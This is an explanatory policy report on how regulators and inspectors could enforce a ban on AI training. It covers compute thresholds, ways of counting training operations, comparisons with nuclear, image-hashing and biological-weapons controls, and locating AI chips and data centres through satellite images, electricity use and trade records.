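# Enforcing a ban on AI development: what regulators, inspectors and police can detect and prove

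## Why a ban on AI development differs from a ban on drugs or illegal images

A ban on AI development is a law or international agreement that forbids people to create certain artificial intelligence systems, either altogether or without a licence. Many proposals target the largest systems, defined by a compute threshold, which is an amount of computation above which the ban applies. Police and inspectors have long enforced bans on heroin, undeclared plutonium and images of child sexual abuse. Each of those bans covers something they can look for, and finding it gives them most of the evidence they need. A ban on AI development prohibits only one use of computers that are otherwise lawful, so an inspector who finds ten thousand processors running in a data centre has not yet found anything illegal.

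### How developers make a model

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are long calculations. The input, such as a sentence converted to numbers, passes through many layers of multiplication and addition to produce the output. The numbers the network multiplies by are called its weights. Everything the model can do depends on these weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more.

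Training is the computation that sets a network's weights. A computer runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the correct one, calculates a small change to each weight that would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It then repeats the process with new examples. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for monitoring AI chips, describes large training runs that make thousands or millions of these updates over weeks or months. Inference means running a finished model. When a user types a question, the network calculates an answer without changing its weights.

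Training and inference both run on AI chips, which are processors designed for the arithmetic of neural networks. Because chips differ in speed, analysts usually state the size of an installation in H100-equivalents, using the H100 chip made by the American company Nvidia as the reference. A single chip would take too long to train a large model, so developers connect many chips into a cluster that works on one task. During training, the chips have to exchange their corrections to the model's weights at every update, which requires far more communication between them than inference does.

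Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. An H100 chip can perform about 990 trillion a second at 16-bit precision, a fairly coarse number format common in AI work, but real programs reach only a fraction of that peak speed, called the utilisation. At 40 per cent utilisation, each chip performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, and a cluster of 10,000 performs about 3 × 10²⁵ in 90 days. One chip would need almost 2,500 years to do the same. The training produces a file of weights. A file of a trillion weights at two bytes each would take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

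### Substances: the laboratory test

When police seize a white powder, a chemist tests a sample to identify the substance. Other questions may follow, such as whether the owner meant to sell it, but the answers do not change what the substance is.

Nuclear safeguards are the most precisely measured control of this kind. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states keep their promises about the peaceful use of nuclear material. Its unit of measurement is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material with which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive device. This is more than a bomb physically needs, because it allows for losses in conversion and manufacture. The agency also estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state with all its facilities ready would need to turn the material into metal components for a weapon.

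| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as oxide or another pure compound; 1–3 months in irradiated fuel |
| High enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same as for plutonium |
| Uranium below 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium | 3–12 months |
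| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months |

The 25 kilograms refers only to the isotope uranium-235. About 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent contains that much, as does 125 kilograms enriched to 20 per cent. The quantity determines how small a loss inspectors must be able to detect, and the conversion time determines how soon they must detect it.

States may lawfully hold plutonium, so it is not contraband in the way heroin is. They may even withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for some military uses, such as submarine propulsion. Nuclear rules therefore also depend on purpose, but inspectors apply them through book-keeping. Under the agreements that cover all of a state's peaceful nuclear material, the IAEA defines diversion as removal for weapons "or for purposes unknown". Inspectors therefore don't have to prove what anybody intended, because the state has to account for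 its material. This works because nobody can copy a kilogram of plutonium or keep it in two stores at once. Inspectors still have to watch for false records and dummy fuel assemblies, and the IAEA says it offers credible assurance rather than certainty.

### Images: the list of known files

Enforcing a ban on images of child sexual abuse requires no chemical analysis, because the file itself is illegal. Police and online platforms use hashing to recognise such files among billions of others. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file and that serves as its fingerprint. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), published by the British communications regulator Ofcom, distinguishes cryptographic from perceptual hashes. Changing one pixel produces a completely different cryptographic hash, so a match means in practice that two files are identical. A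 perceptual hash changes little when the picture changes little, so it usually still matches after someone has resized the image or saved it in another format.

Ofcom gives a small example of perceptual hashing. The program turns the picture grey, shrinks it, divides it into a grid of five by five squares and averages the shade within each square. It then writes a 1 or a 0 for each square, depending on whether the square is lighter or darker than the overall average, and the 25 digits in order are the hash. To compare two pictures, a program can count the positions at which their digits differ and report a match if the count is below a limit the operator has chosen. A higher limit catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed in 2009, uses a more elaborate version of this method to detect abuse images.

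All this depends on a database of hashes that specialist organisations have made from images they have already examined. Matching cannot find a new image, because the database has no entry for it, as *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* acknowledges. The paper also repeats a claim by the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children that PhotoDNA produces less than one false match in a trillion and misses under 2 per cent of known images, but it advises caution because no details were available of how the centre arrived at such low figures. For new images, the children's rights organisation Terre des Hommes describes machine-learning classifiers that estimate whether a picture shows abuse. Classifiers make mistakes, but a person can check the result by looking at the picture.

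If an agency holds a copy of a forbidden model, it can list the cryptographic hash of the weights file and search for identical files, as with illegal images. But any further training changes the weights and therefore the hash, and a newly trained model will not be on any list. An examiner who opens the file sees only numbers. Running the model shows what it can do, but not how much computation went into training it or whether anyone had permission. Laws against models that generate abuse images raise the separate question of what a model is for, which belongs with the policing of inference.

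### Computation: the same act, lawful or unlawful

Shavit writes that even an inspector who knows where a data centre is cannot easily observe whether it is training a model for social benefit or for crime. Both runs use the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Whether a run breaks the law may depend on its size, its purpose or the developer's licence, none of which an inspector can see by looking at the machines.

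A law could define illegal AI development by the size of a run, its purpose, or whether the developer has a licence. Size is the most tangible of these. If a law banned runs of more than 10²⁵ operations, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would cross that limit on its thirtieth day, but the chips would draw the same power and do the same arithmetic on the thirty-first day as on the twenty-ninth. If the law depends on purpose, even an exact count of operations would not show whether a run was legal, because a model that finds flaws in software is useful both to the owner who wants to repair them and to the thief who wants to get in. A licence is a document in a regulator's office, so two companies could carry out identical runs, one lawfully and the other not.

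When a training run ends, the chips' next job overwrites what was in their memory. The file of weights remains, along with whatever logs, invoices and code the operator has kept. Shavit warns that people can then copy the weights undetectably and run the model on consumer graphics cards. He proposes that the chips' built-in software save occasional snapshots of the weights during training, so that an inspector who comes months later has something to examine. He concedes that many of the chips already in use by 2023 lacked the security features for this.

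He takes some encouragement from the nuclear case. The same type of centrifuge can enrich uranium for reactors or, if run longer and in a different configuration, for weapons, yet the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 gave inspectors a way to police the difference. The comparison is fair for chips but weaker for the models trained on them. A laboratory can measure the enrichment of a uranium sample long after the centrifuge has stopped, but no similar test of a model's weights can recover the training compute, let alone show that a licence was missing. Investigating illegal training is closer to investigating financial fraud, where the accounts and transfers are ordinary and the offence comes to light only when somebody reconstructs what people did with them.

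### Biological weapons: an earlier ban by purpose

States have tried to ban a purpose while leaving the equipment lawful. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. Its members undertook never to develop, produce or keep biological agents of a type or in an amount with "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", as quoted in *Biological Weapons*, a page by the United Nations disarmament centre UNRCPD. Specialists call this a general purpose criterion. Zanders, a researcher on the convention, explains that the treaty prohibits whatever has no permitted purpose. The rule therefore also covers newly discovered microbes. But a fermenter stays legal, and so does the culture inside it if the owner is making a vaccine. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *The norm against biological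 weapons* criticizes how little guidance there is on where research crosses into military work, and contrasts the convention with nuclear accords, which specify what to destroy or reduce.

The negotiators did not include inspections in the treaty. According to Cross (2021), American officials thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept them, and the US negotiator called the treaty a "gentleman's agreement". *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (2019) confirms that Moscow would not consider on-site verification before the Stockholm Conference of 1986 and the December 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

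The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* recounts that the Soviet Union was beginning a massive expansion of its weapons programme when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, and that the expansion lasted at least into the 1990s. In 1973 the government set up Biopreparat, outwardly a civilian pharmaceutical and vaccine company, which grew to some forty research and production facilities. The Federation's *Biopreparat* describes a staff split about evenly between developing new weapons and working on cures and antidotes. The cover story was therefore partly true, and a visitor could have seen real medical research. The extent of the violation became known only in the 1990s, and Chas (2022) traces the details to defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected in 1989, and Ken Alibek, a deputy director of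 Biopreparat, followed in 1992.

Tucker's *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol* attributes the convention's failure to prevent such violations to the lack of an inspection system. That is plausible, but the Soviet case cannot prove it. No foreign inspector tried to tell a weapons fermenter from a vaccine fermenter while the programme was secret, so nobody knows how often one would have succeeded. The case does show that signing the convention was not enough to restrain a state that was willing to cheat, and that insiders supplied knowledge that outsiders lacked. Member states have still not set up an inspection system. A working group on strengthening the convention, whose seven subjects include compliance and verification, held its penultimate session in August 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) counted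 five negotiating days left for the group to complete its report for a review conference in 2027.

An inspector of AI development would face the same ambiguity about equipment as a biological inspector, but would have no physical substance to test. A laboratory can identify weapons-grade anthrax from a sample.

### Where scale helps the enforcer

The largest AI models can also be easier to police than drugs. People can make illegal drugs in a kitchen or a barn from widely sold ingredients. A frontier training run, which aims to produce one of the most capable models of its day, needs at least thousands of expensive chips, and now often many times that. Shavit points to the large physical and logistical footprint of such runs, which mostly confines them to sizeable organisations with their own data centres or access to someone else's. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International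 Agreements About AI Development*, add that the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. They would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, whereas narcotics police have no comparable place to start.

The advantage is smaller for smaller training runs. Scher and Thiergart expect that a ban would give developers, who now gather their chips in a few large sites, a reason to spread a run over many smaller ones of perhaps 5,000 chips each. Inspectors might then have to watch fairly small data centres too. Better algorithms would also reduce the number of chips needed for a given result. Shavit leaves small-scale training out of his scheme because a state could police it exhaustively only by watching what citizens do on their personal computers, which he considers unacceptable.

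His scheme therefore assumes that the most dangerous models will continue to need large-scale training, and he notes that specialists disagree about this. Much of the dispute over enforcement is about the same assumption. As long as the models that worry governments take tens of thousands of chips to train, there are few suspects and their purchases are hard to hide. If a few hundred chips become enough, enforcers will face many suspects whose purchases are easy to hide, as drug police do, but they will have no laboratory test to prove that what they seize is illegal.

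### The order of the work

The enforcer may be a national regulator that can impose penalties and demand records, or a foreign inspectorate that can go only where an agreement allows. In both cases, Shavit plans for a "covert adversary", a party that would gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear to comply. Inspectors can deter such a party without catching every violation, as long as detection is likely enough that cheating isn't worth the risk.

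Scher and Thiergart begin by locating the chips, then set aside the sites that could not support a large run, and then check that the remaining ones are not carrying one out. A complete regime has more to do, and the tasks build on one another:

1. Define the offence by something that an inspector can observe or measure.
2. Find the AI chips and the data centres that house them.
3. Check what operators declare against logs and against the records of cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power.
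4. Tell training apart from inference and other computing by signals such as power draw and network traffic.
5. Verify what a particular data centre has computed, for example by repeating a sample of its declared work on trusted hardware.
6. Detect the prohibited running of models, since a file of weights can outlast a failure at any of the earlier steps.
7. Gather evidence that a court or a treaty body will accept, from inspections, seized machines and witnesses.
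8. Judge whether the whole regime is feasible, at a cost and a degree of intrusion that the societies under it will bear.

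## Defining the offence so that a violation can be observed

A legislator who wants to ban AI development has to choose whether to forbid a capability, a purpose, a research method, an amount of training compute or the possession of hardware. The choice determines what inspectors have to look for. Rules that describe the danger most directly are the hardest to check, so many proposals limit compute instead.

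### What a law could forbid

A ban on capability would best fit governments' worries about what AI systems can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capabilities as a better guide to risk than training compute, and as easier to evaluate than risk itself. But an evaluator needs a finished model to test, and by then the developer has committed the offence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. They would also prefer to limit capability, but nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do. Tests of finished models are also immature. MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier report on verification describes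 AI capabilities in 2026 as still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, and warns that a developer might submit a weaker model than the one it uses.

The MIRI draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft adds a legal presumption. If a developer exceeds the treaty's training limits without authorisation, the parties assume that it is trying to build superintelligence. Enforcers then have to prove only that the developer broke the limits.

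If a ban covered AI developed for a particular purpose, inspectors would have to look for evidence of intent in contracts, messages and employees' testimony. Training data can suggest a purpose, but only roughly. A 2023 US executive order set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) names two models, Galactica-120B and Llama-molinst-protein-7b, that could work with such sequences although they were trained mainly on other data. The lower threshold would probably not have covered either model.

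The MIRI draft also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread over many sites, and on the design and manufacture of faster AI chips. For prohibited topics, the ban extends to funding, teaching and publishing. Inspectors would enforce these rules mostly by monitoring people. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and they propose interviews, protection for whistleblowers and checks on where former researchers now work. Inspectors would also read the code of medium-sized training runs, which could use only techniques on an approved list. An unfamiliar technique would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

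The research offence is the least precise. A researcher can have an important idea without using any chips, and officials would have to decide whether the idea would "materially advance" AI toward superintelligence. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is an American precedent. It made certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. The courts never settled whether that is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against the magazine *The Progressive*.

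Possessing hardware is the easiest offence to observe, since an inspector can count chips. But the same chips run services that lawmakers may want to keep. The MIRI draft therefore lets owners keep their chips but requires them to declare any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) extended this limit to the chips' memory.

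A limit on training compute restricts how chips are used but not who may own them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), lists the advantages of such a limit: developers can estimate the total compute before they start training, outsiders can check it without seeing the model's design, and large training runs cost so much that the rule mostly affects rich organisations. A weakness of the limit is that the number of operations only indirectly indicates what a model can do.

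### Thresholds in force and proposed

The thresholds in force in Europe and the United States identify models whose developers have extra duties, and none of them is a ban. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. California's SB 53 uses a threshold ten times higher.

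| Rule | Limit in FLOP | Effect above the limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk, with the duties above | Duties apply since 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency duties | In force since January 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ (10²³ for biological models) | Reports to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California, SB 1047 | 10²⁶ | Safety duties | Vetoed in 2024 |
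| MIRI draft, new training | 10²⁴ | Prohibition | Proposal |
| MIRI draft, further training of a finished model | 10²³ | Prohibition | Proposal |
| MIRI draft, monitored training | 10²² | Advance approval and monitoring | Proposal |

The MIRI limit of 10²⁴ operations is below what developers were already using in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art that August, took about 3 × 10²⁴ to train. Scher and colleagues chose a lower number to leave room for better algorithms, and they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits forced the signatories to scrap existing warships. A separate limit of 10²³ covers existing models. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by the middle of 2025. Many of them have public weights, so a treaty cannot stop people from running them, but it can still forbid large modifications.

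Other proposals set very different thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Four leave the number open, and the rest would prohibit training above 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or, in two cases, 10²⁷ operations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also lists a treaty proposal by Miotti and Wasil with a threshold of 10²¹. The lowest and highest thresholds differ by a factor of a million, although not all mark an outright prohibition. Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and Scher and colleagues describe their own numbers as guesses.

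The monitored band below the MIRI prohibition makes the inspector's task easier. A developer planning a run above 10²² operations would have to submit its code, data and an estimate of the total operations in advance, and could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had approved in writing. An undeclared run of 5 × 10²² operations would therefore be a violation, and inspectors would not have to wait for it to reach the prohibited size of 10²⁴ or prove that it was going to.

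### Two ways to count operations

The first formula uses the design of the model:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, chiefly its weights. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a program divides the training text into. To process one token, the network performs about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations for each, making six in total. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the formula counts only those.

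Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together, and then by six, gives an estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Erben and colleagues compare this with a more detailed calculation that allows for the extra work on long texts and gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. The simpler estimate is only about 6 per cent lower.

The second formula uses the hardware:

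operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

An H100 at 40 per cent utilisation performs 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 86,400, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁹, operations a day. Dividing a threshold by this number gives the chip-days needed to reach it.

| Threshold | H100-days | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 290 | 16 chips for 18 days |
| 10²³ | 2,900 | 100 chips for 29 days |
| 10²⁴ | 29,000 | 1,000 chips for 29 days, or 16 chips for five years |
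| 10²⁵ | 290,000 | 10,000 chips for 29 days |
| 10²⁶ | 2.9 million | 100,000 chips for 29 days |

Scher and colleagues state that 16 chips would reach 10²² operations in around one week, but this would require the chips to run at peak speed throughout. According to Erben and colleagues, language model training achieves between 20 and 60 per cent of peak speed in practice. At those speeds, a thousand chips would need 19 to 58 days to reach 10²⁴ operations. An inspector who knows only how many chips a company has and how long they ran can therefore be wrong by a factor of three about the number of operations performed.

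The number format also matters, because chips typically work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. At the same utilisation, a cluster using 8-bit numbers would reach the limit in half the time. If a law counted each 8-bit operation as half an operation, developers could perform twice as many before breaking it. The MIRI draft prevents this by using the higher of two totals, the operations performed and their 16-bit equivalent.

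For 23 models whose developers had published enough information, the two formulas' results differed on average by a factor of 1.4. Regulators can compare the results to look for false declarations. Erben and colleagues suggest reporting both results and using their geometric mean, the square root of their product. They consider errors of this size tolerable because the thresholds are ten times apart. That is reasonable for a rule that triggers paperwork. In a criminal trial, however, an estimate of 1.2 × 10²⁴ against a limit of 10²⁴ would leave obvious room for doubt, so prosecutors would probably have to concentrate on runs well above the limit.

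### What belongs in the total

Both formulas need a rule about which computation to include. The EU AI Act refers to the "cumulative" amount used for training, and one of its recitals extends this to activities meant to improve the model before its release. Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test, which counts any computation that directly changes the final model's parameters or produces training material specific to that model in its current state. They would exclude abandoned experiments. They would also exclude synthetic data, which is text that one AI model writes to train others, if developers can reuse it elsewhere. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the recital, which expressly includes synthetic data.

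The amount of computation a regulator measures can depend heavily on which operations the rule counts. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations per move to search through possible continuations and about 10¹¹ to learn from the result. A regulator who counted only the learning would miss more than 99 per cent of the work. Erben and colleagues include the search, because the games were useful mainly to the version of the program that played them.

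Combined models are harder to classify. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10²⁵ operations each and builds them into one larger mixture-of-experts model. The regulator could count the total, 10²⁶, or only the largest component, 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest component for simplicity, while admitting that this could let companies hide computation. Their system can tolerate that risk because the Commission can also examine a model's capabilities. A ban that relied only on the amount of computation would need to count the total.

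Repeated updates cause a similar problem. Some developers may come to train a model continuously, without a clear beginning or end, and others continue training models that somebody else has published. A limit on each run then does little to restrict total training unless the law adds successive runs together. Hooker points out that this total is hard to calculate when different organisations carried out different stages and none has the full record.

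### Why a fixed threshold drifts

Even a perfect count of training operations would become a less reliable guide to capability over time. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that better algorithms cut the training compute needed for a given level of performance to a third each year. At that rate, 10²⁴ operations would achieve after two years what had previously taken 9 × 10²⁴, and after four years what had taken about 8 × 10²⁵. Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress.

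The figure is uncertain, and small differences in it compound over time. If efficiency doubled each year, it would increase 16-fold over four years, but if it grew fivefold each year, it would increase 625-fold. Erben and colleagues explain that measuring efficiency experimentally at the scale of the largest models is prohibitively expensive. But they think the computation used for leading models, which grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, was still growing faster than efficiency.

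Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ operations, while Scher and colleagues would start at 10²⁴ and might lower it later. They disagree mainly about the purpose of the threshold. Erben and colleagues want regulators to examine the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and a fixed limit soon covers too many. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. Scher and colleagues want to keep a certain level of capability out of reach, so they worry about the models that stay below the limit. They would ban research on algorithms largely for this reason. If efficiency kept improving, people could eventually train a dangerous model on ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues, like Shavit, do not want to monitor.

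Developers first train a model on a huge body of text (pre-training) and then improve it in shorter stages (post-training), which have also become more important. These stages may include fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, that would be less than 3 × 10²² operations, well below MIRI's post-training limit of 10²³.

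Reinforcement learning can take much more computation. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations in total, according to MIRI's figures. Erben and colleagues estimate that post-training accounted for about 20 per cent of the total, or 8 × 10²³ operations, which is eight times MIRI's limit. Improving a model this way would therefore breach the separate post-training limit, but inspectors would have to detect it, and reinforcement learning is harder to recognise from outside than pre-training.

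A little extra training can still have a large effect. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which specialised fine-tuning raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 45 to 68 per cent, using about 2 per cent as much compute as the original training. Small models still seem less flexible across subjects, so this result does not mean they can replace large ones in general.

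In distillation, a developer uses a large "teacher" model to train a smaller "student". The student may do nearly as well on many tasks, but its count of training operations does not normally include those used to train the teacher. Training on synthetic data can have the same effect. If a ban begins after powerful models have become public, regulators therefore cannot assume that every capable small model needed a large training run of its own, because much of its ability may have come from an older model.

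More inference can improve a model without further training, for example when a user lets it reason at length or generates many answers and chooses the best. Hooker cites estimates that such techniques improve performance by 5 to 20 times. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below the threshold might become as powerful as one above it, although an older model may be unable to make good use of a hundred thousand times more inference. But if a law counted inference toward the threshold, the same weights would be legal or illegal depending on how somebody used them.

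### Hooker's objections and the replies

Hooker, who headed the research lab Cohere For AI when she wrote her essay, concludes that compute thresholds as governments have designed them are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Erben and colleagues respond directly to her, but both sides discuss rules that select models for extra scrutiny, so a response that works for the EU AI Act may not work for a ban.

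Her main objection is that compute is an unreliable guide to performance. Falcon 180B does worse than Llama-3 8B, which has less than a twentieth as many parameters. Among models with up to 13 billion parameters, the best daily scores on one public leaderboard rose from an average of about 39 per cent to 77 per cent in two years. These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because they compare models by size, not training compute. By the first formula, training a small model on much more text can take as many operations as training a large one. The examples do show that better data and methods make small models more capable, which Erben and colleagues accept.

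Their reply relies on another part of Article 51, which lets the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, even if its training used fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The EU therefore need not lower the threshold whenever a small model turns out to be dangerous. This is a good answer for a law about supervision, since the Commission can impose duties on a provider after the model exists, but a ban on training has to prevent the model from being created. A state could still prohibit the use or sale of a designated model, but it could not fairly punish the developer for a training run that was legal at the time.

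Hooker also objects that governments never explained why they chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. The US order's biological threshold of 10²³ illustrates her point, because a model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold without appearing more dangerous than earlier models. Erben and colleagues agree that regulators should give their reasons, and suggest setting the threshold to capture as many leading models as the regulator can properly examine. A ban cannot use that reasoning, because its threshold has to mark a level of danger, and the evidence for any particular level is poor.

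Her complaint that the laws don't make clear how to count operations is easier to meet, and the reporting and inclusion rules above largely address it. Those rules will need regular revision as training methods change. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a separate study with the same short title as the JRC report, also supports using both compute and capability, with compute thresholds as one tool among many and capability tests as a supplement.

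Hooker argues that fixed thresholds go out of date. She would replace them with a threshold that adjusts automatically, set at a percentile of the models released each year, and with an index that combines several measures of risk. Erben and colleagues prefer a permanent expert body that keeps the threshold under review. A percentile would not work for a ban, because some models are always at the top of the distribution, however harmless they are, and a developer could not know before starting a training run whether its model would be among them.

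An expert body is more practical, and the MIRI draft includes one. The body's director-general could change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council, initially the United States and China, approved it. Leading models take two to six months to train, so a new limit could make a run illegal partway through. A national law could apply the new limit only to runs that start after the limit is published, which would be fairer to developers but would let runs already under way finish. It could instead order developers to stop at the new limit and punish only those who continue. Inspectors could enforce that order only if they knew which runs were in progress.

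## Finding the chips and the data centres

Inspectors have to find the chips before they can learn which training runs are in progress. A government can photograph a foreign data centre from space without permission, but it needs help from the owner, the manufacturer or both to count the chips inside. The methods that need the least access work only on the largest sites. For smaller sites, enforcers depend on records of who bought the chips and where they are now.

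### Satellite and thermal images

Epoch AI, a research organisation, maintains a public database of large AI data centres. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish such a site in satellite images: cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. A warehouse can be just as large but has only trucks and loading bays around it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Images with pixels 50 centimetres across show most of these features, but counting the fans on a cooling unit requires pixels of about 30 centimetres.

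Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much computing a building can support. Epoch AI's analysts count the cooling units, measure their fans and calculate how much heat they can remove. At a Google building in Omaha they saw seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and estimated that the towers could remove 210.5 megawatts (MW) of heat. The water flow listed in a permit for the towers implies almost exactly the same figure.

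Epoch AI says 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its analysts adjusted the model behind them to fit some of the data they test it against, so the error at an unfamiliar site may be larger. They can also misidentify cooling equipment. When they mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

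Those errors concern sites already found. Epoch AI's leads come largely from news reports, company announcements, social media posts and other databases, and a secret site might appear in none of these. In November 2026 its database covered an estimated 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 78 per cent. A government that searched systematically would probably find more, but small sites would still be hard to find. The Federation of American Scientists limits its study to data centres of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy city buildings that look like their neighbours.

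Infrared cameras can also help inspectors find data centres by their heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes them as particularly promising for concealed sites, because the heat is difficult to mask, but acknowledges that a determined state could still try to hide the building or its cooling. A thermal image also shows only that something inside is hot, which is true of many factories. Epoch AI uses thermal images from drones mainly to tell when a known data centre has started operating. A foreign inspectorate would need permission to fly drones.

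Satellite images are more dependable for checking what a company or state has declared. The Federation's study compared public announcements with images of two sites, in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, Tennessee, and found inconsistencies at both. Inspectors could check a declared construction schedule in the same way, but the images would not show the number or type of chips indoors.

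### Electricity use

An inspector who knows how many chips a site has can estimate its electricity use, and can also work backwards from the electricity to the chips. Epoch AI uses these formulas:

IT power = chips × server power per chip × 1.14

total power = IT power × 1.2 to 1.4

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment uses. The factor of 1.14 allows for equipment outside the AI servers. The last factor, which covers cooling and electrical losses, is about 1.2 at the largest cloud companies and 1.4 elsewhere. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, but Nvidia's eight-chip server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or about 1.3 kW per chip, because it also contains ordinary processors, memory and fans.

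| | 100,000 H100s | 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 70 MW | 11 kW |
| Complete servers | 128 MW | 20 kW |
| All computing equipment | 145 MW | 23 kW |
| Whole site, with cooling | 174–203 MW | 28–33 kW |
| American homes with the same average use | 145,000–170,000 | 23–27 |

The last row assumes that a home averages about 1.2 kW over the year. The larger installation uses as much electricity as the homes of a sizeable city, so no grid operator could overlook it. The smaller one uses about as much as a modest office building, and a large supermarket typically uses several times as much as that. Some new sites are far bigger than either. OpenAI's data centre at Abilene, Texas, will need enough electricity for the population of Seattle, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

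Satellite searches could miss sites capable of reaching the MIRI draft's training limit of 10²⁴ operations. A 100 MW site can power about 50,000 H100s, which would reach the limit in 14 hours at 40 per cent utilisation. At the same utilisation, a thousand H100s would reach it in 29 days while drawing only about 2 MW, as much as many factories and hospitals use.

A domestic regulator can demand meter readings from the electricity company. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a foreign government could obtain grid data through espionage or use devices to measure activity on the grid. They expect coarse measurements to reveal only large violations. A grid operator's meters do not record the power that some data centres generate for themselves. However, gas turbines are visible from above, and in the United States they require an air quality permit.

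Even an exact power reading leaves the amount of computing uncertain, because chips differ in efficiency. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia uses 170 MW of IT power to run Huawei chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The same power would run about 117,000 actual H100s, so an inspector who wrongly assumed the site used H100s would overestimate its computing capacity by more than 40 per cent.

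### Customs and financial records

Customs officers can check import records for more chips than a region's declared data centres need. Wasil and colleagues propose that banks also report large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, as they already report suspected money laundering. Investigators can use these records without access to the suspected site, but the records don't cover chips that a country makes for itself.

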